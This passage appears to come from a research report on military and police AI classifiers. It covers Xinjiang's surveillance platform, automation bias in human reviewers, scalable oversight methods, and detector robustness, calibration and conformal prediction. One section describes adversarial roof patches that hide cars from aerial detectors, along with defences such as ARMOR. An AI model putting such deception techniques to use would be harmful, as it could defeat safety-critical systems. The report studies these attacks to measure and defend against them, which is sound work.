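Surveillance in Xinjiang continues, but there is little recent evidence about this platform. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* summarises a 2026 Financial Times article reporting that many camps have closed while mass imprisonment and pervasive surveillance continue. The Washington research group C4ADS studied government purchases in *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) and found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI systems that identify people by their bodies. Tatlow and Feng (2026) note in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that the study's 112,077 procurement records for Xinjiang end in April 2025.

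C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes the platform in the present tense, as one of the systems that process data from checkpoints and phone detectors. The group's work on data centres (C4ADS, 2026), based partly on government documents from 2024 and 2025, shows that the region has the computing infrastructure for such a system. This evidence does not show how many people the platform now flags or what happens to them. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) explains that such evidence is scarce because researchers have lost much of their access to China and data security laws treat routine information-gathering as potential espionage.

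By 2020, officials were already using the platform's data beyond detention, to screen applicants for police jobs and to choose "politically reliable" people for labour transfers to factories elsewhere in China. The company that built the platform also won a contract for a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region.

### What counts as an error

The platform flagged Ms T correctly by its own criteria, because she had received the calls, but the flag identified no offence under Chinese criminal law. Whether it was an error by the government's standard depends on what the government wanted.

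If the aim was to find terrorists, the criteria were extremely poor. Another of the leaked bulletins concerned Zapya, a file-sharing app that also appears on the Aksu List as a reason for detention. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform found 1,869,100 Uyghur users, of whom 32 had joined terrorist organisations. If people were flagged for using Zapya alone, about one flag in 58,000 would be correct. Even if there were 100 times as many terrorists, only about one in 584 would be. On the Aksu List, officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of detentions, and they did not accuse even those people of violence.

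This would be a failure of specification like the one reported for Lavender, where the training labels covered civil defence workers as well as fighters. But an authority that wanted to detain only terrorists should have been alarmed when one week's flags led to more than 16,000 detentions. The June 2017 bulletin instead lists six problems, such as people who had moved away or were using a dead person's documents, and tells officials to try harder. All six problems concern people whom officials could not find, identify or easily deal with, not people flagged for harmless behaviour.

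The authorities therefore more likely wanted to control anyone whose loyalty they doubted, and Ms T's flag served that purpose. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, went further, telling ICIJ that the apparent randomness creates fear because people do not know when they are "not OK". If Hoffman is right, even a flag based on a faulty record could serve the system's purpose.

### How detention became evidence

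The platform treats the results of earlier detentions as signs of danger. One of the 36 person types is someone who has already been through "political education". The app also sends officers to investigate relatives of people newly held for endangering security. Nur, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that the family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took Nur away.

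The loop has four steps:

1. The platform flags someone for a lawful act, and officials detain that person.
2. The detention goes into the person's record, and relatives acquire a link to a detainee.
3. The platform flags the relatives because of that link, and officials detain some of them.
4. The original detainee now appears to belong to a suspicious family, which seems to confirm the original flag.

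The June 2017 bulletin encouraged this. It told officials to enter "unreliable" people into the platform so that its sensors would give warnings about them, and to treat people more severely when several members of a supposed gang had tags. It also told police to combine data on behaviour and relationships into a "chain of evidence" for prosecutors.

Such a loop can grow even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose each detention leads to flags on three relatives, and officials detain 67% of the people flagged, as they did that week. Then 100 detentions lead to about 200 more, and those 200 lead to about 400 more. Real growth would slow as the same relatives came up repeatedly, and officials may have detained flagged relatives less often than other flagged people. With one flagged relative per detention, the original 100 would lead to only about 200 further detentions in total.

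The loop also makes the platform look accurate. That week, officials detained 87% of the 18,904 flagged people they were able to detain. A supervisor who counted every detention as a confirmed flag could report a precision of 87%. But no court had tested the suspicions, and a Xinjiang official told Human Rights Watch that local quotas had led officers to "arrest people randomly". A quota can produce a high detention rate even when the flags are inaccurate.

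A fairer test would have investigators examine flagged people and a random sample of unflagged people in the same way, without knowing who had been flagged. If they wanted to detain 87% of the unflagged group too, the flags would contain no information. Even a large difference between the groups would show only that the platform could predict whom officials distrusted.

### Better engineering for the same owner

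Calibrated scores would help the authorities rank people by how likely officials were to judge them disloyal, which would be useful when camps were short of space, as the Xinjiang official said they were. A more robust system would be harder to evade with a borrowed identity card or a phone registered to someone else. Greater accuracy would help some residents, such as people flagged because of a mistake in their records, but it would not help Ms T.

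Closer supervision of officers could do more harm. The same official said that they and their colleagues later "rarely marked someone as suspicious". When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. They could not have finished the checks if they had taken them seriously. This is one person's account, so it does not show how widespread the practice was. If it was common, careless checking protected people from detention. The app already logs officers' locations and scores their work, and stricter monitoring would remove some of that protection.

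An independent oversight body, by contrast, could reject the criteria themselves. International privacy standards require independent authorisation of such surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in the detention decisions, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

### What the operator wants and what is right

Alignment researchers have long distinguished between these two aims. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and deliberately leaves open whether the operator wants something good. A classifier does not try to do anything, but one can still compare its specification with its operator's aims. If the aim in Xinjiang was political control, the platform matched it well.

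Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, interests and values. Gabriel argues that AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. The platform fails that standard because the people it monitors had no say in the criteria and no means of challenging a flag.

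A third possible standard is the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, even from the people they serve. A comparable rule in Xinjiang could have blocked any detention that a prosecutor or court had not approved. The constitution requires that approval, but the authorities who ignored the requirement would also have controlled the software that enforced it. Even if the rule had been enforced, China's broad definitions of terrorism and extremism would have allowed many detentions.

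Arguably, all this is a political question rather than a technical one. Lower error rates would not have freed Ms T, and Human Rights Watch's main demands are political: shut down the platform, delete its data and release the detainees. Engineers also have a good reason to leave such choices to governments, because a few companies that built their own morality into every public system would hold great, unaccountable power.

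The reply is that engineers cannot avoid the choice, because every specification contains one. Before the platform could flag anyone, someone had to decide that seldom using the front door was suspicious, and a developer had to write that into the app. Following the operator's wishes without question is also a moral choice. This is a convincing argument that the developers share responsibility, since they took part in the policy when they turned it into code. It does not show that they had a technical remedy. They could have refused the work or made the criteria public, but a more accurate program would still have served the same policy.

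## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's wrong label

Armies and police forces usually defend their classifiers by saying that a person checks the output. Outsiders rarely learn how many mistakes that person catches. Experimenters can measure the catch rate in their own studies because they decide in advance which labels are wrong. They have found that people both accept wrong labels (overreliance, or automation bias) and overrule correct ones (algorithm aversion).

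### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Military Academy cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

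On the easier pictures, when the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in an estimated 18.2% of trials, and cadets in 8.3%. The study's other figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they are shares of all the easy AI trials, including those where the advice was right. Neither set of figures includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, though they would also let the error through.

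The two groups seemed equally prone to undue distrust. About 45% of all the easy trials counted as rejections of correct advice, but this measure is hard to interpret. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this would mean people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. Many of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study did not test this. The cadets also knew more about AI, scored higher in practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI knowledge.

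The public group came from an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But their measure combines switches to right and wrong answers, so the 16% could reflect either better judgement or more stubbornness.

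Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often when the AI advised them on harder pictures, and about 1.7 points more often when the experimenters described the AI as extensively tested. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a similar willingness to switch in a higher-stakes simulation. Their participants judged whether people were enemy combatants or civilians and reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, although the robot disagreed at random.

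### Judging faces after an algorithm has

In face matching trials, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. The average person gets 10–30% of unfamiliar pairs wrong without help, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were and found that seeing an earlier verdict shifted the ratings. The effect did not depend on whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be deference to whoever judged first, which would also weaken a second human check.

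Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested time limits. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. That is a large improvement, but simply accepting every verdict would have given them 92.3%, so they must have overruled many correct ones. They also accepted wrong ones:

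| Viewing time | Final accuracy, all pairs | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 31.1% |

A relative fall of 44.4% would reduce an accuracy of 50% to about 28%. The extra seconds may have helped people resist wrong verdicts, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the difference could be due to chance. People's confidence in their own judgement made a clearer difference. They switched to a wrong verdict in 33% of cases when they had been guessing and in 6.7% when they had felt sure.

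Another trial imitated a police face search. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a robber's picture with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were about equally likely to accuse each of the three. In total, 110 of the 149 accused somebody, although all three candidates were presumably innocent.

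Other trials have tested whether more information about the algorithm helps. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 people that an algorithm was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, though the algorithm was always the same. The description made no significant difference to how well people did. In another experiment, 75 people saw a similarity score next to some of the verdicts. The score raised their accuracy by about 1% overall but did not help when the verdict was wrong.

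Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw an algorithm's similarity scores were less biased towards answering "match" than those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", but no more accurate. At a border, that bias lets in people with someone else's passport. The algorithm made no mistakes on the test, and the researchers told participants that it was more than 99.9% accurate, but none of the 110 participants equalled its result.

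### Air Force operators and machine-made plans

The US Air Force has tested AI recommendations with professional operators in a series of exercises called DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports that machine support made decisions faster and better in the first exercise.

In the second, software matched weapons and aircraft to targets that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as using an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management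 speed accuracy* (2025), reports a much larger advantage for the machines, with 30 times as many options.

The third exercise produced better plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best systems' options were viable, compared with 48% of the options people produced in about 19 minutes. At least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners, according to Breaking Defense (2026). These results are strong evidence that software can draft plans well, although they compare the best machines with typical human performance. They do not measure how many of the bad options operators would have caught. It is also harder for an operator to check whether a man is a militant than whether a weapon suits the forecast weather.

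Professionals sometimes distrust machines too. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant would be dangerous switched it off before it could help. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants questioned a robot's moral advice even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may therefore reject a machine's advice about whether an attack is right but accept its label for who is a combatant, even though that label can largely determine whether the attack is right.

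### Why rare errors are the hardest to spot

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and first studied it in visual search, the task of finding an object in a picture. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that found the same effect in face matching. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

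Reviewers miss wrong labels partly because they expect labels to be right. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct labels needs stronger evidence before objecting to the next one. This is sensible if approving a wrong target is only as bad as rejecting a right one, because most objections would be mistaken, but it is dangerous if approving a wrong target is nine times as bad.

Experience with a reliable machine has a similar effect. Kokje and colleagues describe a trial in which people who had seen only correct verdicts for a round, and received feedback on their answers, then relied on the machine more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* explains that a good algorithm's few remaining errors are also harder to recognise, because they probably involve lookalikes.

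The evidence for the prevalence effect in face matching is mixed. Kokje and colleagues set the share of mismatches at 50%, 10% or 5% and found no significant change in accuracy, though people became more inclined to answer "match". Their test was weak because the 10% and 5% blocks, of 40 pairs each, contained only four and two mismatches. Unlike Kokje and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each answer whether it was right. People who review targets seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them could be smaller.

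If it does apply, a better classifier still helps, but reviewers cancel part of the benefit by missing a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 nominations, half of them wrong, and a reviewer misses 25% of the errors. The reviewer approves 125 wrong nominations. Developers then improve the classifier until only 100 nominations are wrong, but the reviewer now misses 50% of them. Wrong approvals fall to 50, but they would have fallen to 25 if the reviewer had still missed only 25%.

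### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| | Nominated | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Right | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |

The approved list is still 70/925, or about 7.6%, wrong. With e for the share of nominations that are wrong, r for the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects and s for the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects, the general formula is:

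share wrong after review = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

The reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the errors to lower the share of wrong nominations on the list to 1%, if they still rejected 5% of the right ones. A second, equally good reviewer would lower the share from 7.6% to 5.7%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which the people checking the Minab target probably did not.

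The reviewer rejects more right nominations than wrong ones but is still useful. If a wrongful strike is again weighted at nine missed targets, striking everyone on the original list causes 900 units of harm. After review, 70 wrongful strikes and 45 missed targets cause 70 × 9 + 45 = 675 units, a quarter less. A more distrustful reviewer who caught the same 30 errors but rejected 270 right nominations would do no good, because they would remove 30% of both the right and the wrong nominations and leave the approved list as inaccurate as the original.

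An agency could measure r by planting nominations it knows are wrong among the real ones and counting how many of the planted ones reviewers reject. It would need to remove any that reviewers missed before anyone acted on them. Planting would also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers more alert.

### What volunteers cannot show

The volunteers in these studies faced no enemy, and their mistakes killed nobody. The cadets earned a small course bonus, and Mueller and colleagues paid their participants £4.50. Real stakes could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's wrong label. Mueller and colleagues suggest that border officials might be less biased because they know the possible consequences of missing a false passport. A Patriot crew had the opposite incentive, since failing to fire at a real missile could have killed them.

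Experience does not always make people better at matching faces. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, although specialist examiners do much better.

A bigger difference is that the participants usually had the evidence in front of them. They could compare two faces or check the shape of a wing, whereas someone reviewing a score based on phone records may have nothing comparable to look at. The advice in the aircraft study was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any army would accept in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with consistently accurate aids, so the cadets might make more of these errors with a more accurate aid.

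The aircraft study also could not test errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alarm, and it does not cover reviewers acting under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders rather than with anyone's psychology. The 20-second reviews that Lavender's users described may be an example, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

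### What scalable oversight research adds

Alignment researchers study a related problem under the name of scalable oversight. Besides debate between AI systems, the main methods are:

- critique, in which a model points out flaws in another model's output
- recursive reward modelling, in which people train models to judge outputs and then use them to help train more capable ones
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and may end up better than the supervisor

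Researchers can try these out by "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts mark the results.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that critique has a weakness too, since critics can invent flaws.

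The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI system fact-checked 1,918 AI-written sentences. The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people did better, at 71.3% to the system's 60.5%. Passing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the system had found.

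When raters saw the system's explanation, verdict and confidence instead of plain evidence, they relied on the system too much. As they gained practice, the plain evidence also stopped helping. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result. On 122 questions where an AI was unsure, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it when the AI was wrong.

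The lesson about evidence carries over best. An analyst who sees the photographs or call records before the score can judge them first, and may be less inclined to agree with the machine. The system might still select only the records that support its label, so the analyst would also need access to the rest. Asking for arguments on both sides could also be worth adapting. It gained nothing overall in Recchia and colleagues' study because right and wrong answers counted equally, but in targeting, catching more errors could justify rejecting more correct nominations.

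Debate and critique transfer less well because they need reasoning to examine. A language model can set out the steps behind its answer, and a critic can challenge them, but a classifier's score of 83 comes with no steps to challenge. Developers could have a language model argue for and against each nomination, but both arguments would rely on the same surveillance data, and the model could not independently check who was holding the phone.

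All these studies also relied on known correct answers. Jain and colleagues could calculate that people beat the system on 280 sentences only because careful raters had established which sentences were true. After an air strike, nobody may ever learn whether the dead man was a militant, and the reviewer's approval may be the only record of what he was. If developers retrained the classifier on the decisions in the example above, 70 of the 925 people labelled as militants would be civilians, and 45 of the 75 people labelled as civilians would be militants.

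## Experiments on detectors: changed conditions, deliberate deception and honest confidence

Reviewers catch only some of a classifier's errors, so it matters how many errors reach them and whether the classifier's scores show which cases are doubtful. Researchers can measure both on satellite, drone, infrared and radar images whose contents they know. Most of these images show civilian buildings, cars and landscapes rather than weapons, but the results are public, whereas the US military keeps Maven's field accuracy classified.

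### New places, weather and cameras

Al Emadi (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, trained six detectors on satellite images from one region or disaster and tested them on others. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector both for finding objects and for being right about the ones it reports. The loss is:

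drop = 100 × (familiar score − new score) / familiar score

The familiar score comes from detectors trained on images from the same region or disaster as the test images. In the flood and hurricane tests, the detectors had to find buildings and label them damaged or undamaged.

| Test images | Smallest drop among the six detectors | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Climate zone A | 36% | 49% |
| Climate zone B | 7% | 25% |
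| Climate zone C | 41% | 56% |
| Floods in India | 51% | 72% |
| Floods in the United States | 61% | 93% |
| Four North American hurricanes | 53% | 86% |

The 93% drop was for Faster R-CNN, an older detector that scored 25.5 on American floods when trained on American floods and 1.8 when trained on Indian ones. Even the differences between two hurricanes on the same continent cut every detector's score by more than half.

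The detector GLIP did better on a new disaster when its training images were more varied. On Hurricane Florence, it scored 40.8 after training on Florence itself, 19.0 on average after training on one other hurricane, and 30.7 after training on the other three together. Training on the three hurricanes therefore recovered just over half of the loss without any images of Florence. An army could collect varied images in peacetime, though it would have to guess which conditions it will meet.

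A bigger or more specialised model seems to help less. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight large satellite-image models on new periods, places, scales and sensors. The models did about 20% worse under these conditions, whatever their size, design or training method, and were about as robust as general-purpose vision models.

Averages like this can hide much worse results in particular conditions. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) altered satellite and aerial images in twelve ways, including haze, cloud, noise and rotation. One model, SATLAS, classified 91% of the original scenes correctly and 74% of the altered ones on average, but only 32% when the images had motion blur. A buyer who saw only the average would not know to avoid using the model on a drone whose shaking blurs its images.

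Infrared detectors do not transfer easily from one camera to another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that looks for small drones in infrared video. On one dataset, 3% of detections were wrong when the software had trained on that dataset, and 76% were wrong when it had trained on others. In some videos, the detector abruptly lost the target when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast.

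Radar works through cloud and darkness, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that recognition software often does worse when the radar's downward viewing angle or the target's configuration changes. Labelled radar images are expensive, so developers often simulate them. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 21,600 images in under ten minutes, but warns that software trained on simulated images tends to do poorly on real measurements.

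Some newer detectors search for whatever object a user names, so they need no training for each new target, but they perform poorly on overhead views. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best detector reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and hit rate) of 0.53 out of 1 on the easiest images, and performance was worse on images closer to operational satellite data.

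A new region usually brings different weather, buildings and camera angles at once, so it is often hard to tell which change caused a detector to fail. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for mixing changes in this way. A simulation can change one thing at a time, as *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) does with six kinds of weather, but the results may not hold for real photographs.

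### Patterns that hide a car

An opponent can also deceive a detector with an adversarial pattern, a design that exploits quirks in what the detector has learned so that it misses an object a person would easily see. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), researchers first tried stickers and patches against ground-level detectors, and den Hollander and colleagues later explored patches as camouflage against aerial ones.

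Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026, *ARMOR*) tested printed patches on the roofs of real cars, filmed from above by a fixed camera. They compared the original detector with one retrained on images of the same street and a third that was retrained and also used their defence, ARMOR. A detector usually reports a car when its confidence is at least 0.50.

| Patch on the roof | Original detector | Retrained detector | With ARMOR |
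|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed, designed against the original detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, designed against the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

ARMOR blacks out everything except the cars in the training images, so that the detector learns to rely on the car rather than the background. It also puts random patterns on the cars, so that the detector learns to handle patches. The last round of training includes ordinary images again, because without them the detector reports many cars that do not exist.

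Other defences did much worse. One searches the image for patches and covers them, and another compresses the image to blur them out. Against the strongest simulated patches, none of the other defences kept confidence above 0.30.

The results for ARMOR are encouraging but narrow. The printed patches were designed against the original detector, so the street test does not show how ARMOR would do against an opponent who had studied it. In simulation, a modified attack lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. ARMOR was also less confident than the retrained detector when there was motion blur and no patch (0.65 compared with 0.95), so it might miss more ordinary cars from a moving drone.

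These patches hide vehicles, which mainly harms the army using the detector. A pattern that made a bus look like a missile launcher would be more dangerous to civilians, but the experiments do not show how difficult it would be to make one.

An adversary can use decoys without knowing how the detector works. A good dummy tank looks like a tank, so more training on pictures of tanks won't help the detector tell them apart. Maven's detectors had the same specification problem with wrecks in Ukraine. A second sensor could help if, for example, the dummy gives off less heat than a real tank.

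### What the Pentagon's research produced

DARPA ran a program on these attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the system and are increasingly strong against defences. The program's public results include test software such as Armory, which lets researchers try a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios (DARPA, 2021).

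The program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). A state-of-the-art defence is not necessarily strong, as the results for ARMOR's rivals show. A defence that passes tests against known attacks may also fail against one designed to beat it.

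A newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to find out how much this matters in combat. DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems are therefore largely unknown. SABER is assembling a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles used in the tests have colour cameras and laser scanners, the drone has colour and thermal cameras, and the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. This is a harder and more realistic test than fooling a single camera. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that the plan included four exercises over nine months. No results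 appear to be public.

CDAO funds the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of tools for routine testing. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* reproduces the call to industry, which covered software that classifies images or detects objects in them. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, July 2024) shows how an engineer could use the tools to test models from both vendors and the government.

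In its 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, CDAO predicted that changing data would degrade performance over time and that adversaries would adapt. CDAO's *PATHWAY TO AI READINESS* now suggests that offices ask whether they have tools for continuous monitoring. But this self-assessment has little effect if an office can answer "no" and still deploy the system.

### Measuring calibration

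When accuracy falls, a system can still be useful if its confidence falls too. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share that is right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions:

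| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. All of this error comes from the group that a commander is most likely to act on. That group's confidence of 0.95 passes the 90% strike threshold from the earlier examples, even though its true accuracy is only 0.80.

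A low ECE does not make a system useful either. If half the vehicles in an area are military, a program that gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones are military.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of images with known labels. With raw outputs z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is:

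p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Suppose a classifier chooses between "tank" and "truck", and its raw outputs for an image are 4 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the probability of "tank" is 98%. If the classifier is right on only 88 of 100 calibration images with outputs like these, developers would set T to about 2, which lowers the probability to 88%. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so it cannot correct a wrong label.

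The method works well when new images resemble the calibration images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that the method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.16% to 1.14% in one test on a standard set of small photographs.

Cloud removed the benefit of temperature scaling for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on 16 image models and fitted the temperature T on 400 clear images from each of four datasets. They then added simulated cloud at five levels of severity. At the middle level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the models trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. General-purpose models had a lower ECE, but scaling did not reduce it either (0.241 before and 0.251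 after).

No ordinary camera can see through thick cloud, so some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. The models also remained confident, which is a more serious fault. Suppose cloud reduces accuracy in the tank example from 88% to 60% while the raw outputs stay at 4 and 0. The right T would now be about 10, but the system still divides by 2 and reports 88% confidence.

Two other, more elaborate methods did only somewhat better. Averaging five separately trained classifiers partly helped under moderate cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty more directly, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. That could suit a system that mostly flies in bad weather, but an army would need to know the weather in advance.

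Developers rarely check for this problem. Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers that introduced models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of calibration.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reviews several other fixes. Developers can fit T on artificially altered images, but this helps only if the alterations resemble the changes the system will meet. They can also lower the classifier's confidence for images that look unlike the training images. The second method doesn't require them to predict the conditions, so it seems better suited to war, although the review calls for more tests on real changes.

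### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the true label with a probability the developer chooses. It needs only a calibration set of labelled images and works with any classifier.

Suppose that developers want 90% coverage, meaning that the set should contain the truth nine times in ten, and have 19 calibration images. The method has four steps:

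1. For each calibration image, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 19 results and take the 18th smallest. Say that it is 0.70.
3. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
4. If the classifier gives "tank" 55%, "truck" 35% and "bus" 10%, report the set {tank, truck}.

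The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the other 19. Its result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so the chance that its rank is 18 or less is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, though a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

A set of labels can be more useful to a reviewer than a score. If it contains both "barracks" and "school", the reviewer knows what to check. But a set can be too large to help. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, tested a version of the method on satellite images from five parts of the world. Coverage was 88.6% against a target of 90%, and the median set contained about seven of the 62 possible labels. Coverage was lower in Asia and Europe. The calibration images came from the same five regions as the test images, so the test was easier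 than one in a new region.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose trucks make up 90% of the calibration images and tanks 10%, and the sets contain the correct label for 95% of trucks but only 45% of tanks. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. If the system moves to the front line, where half of the vehicles are tanks, coverage falls to 70%, although neither vehicle has become harder to recognise. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this kind of failure by changing the mix of labels in a medical test set.

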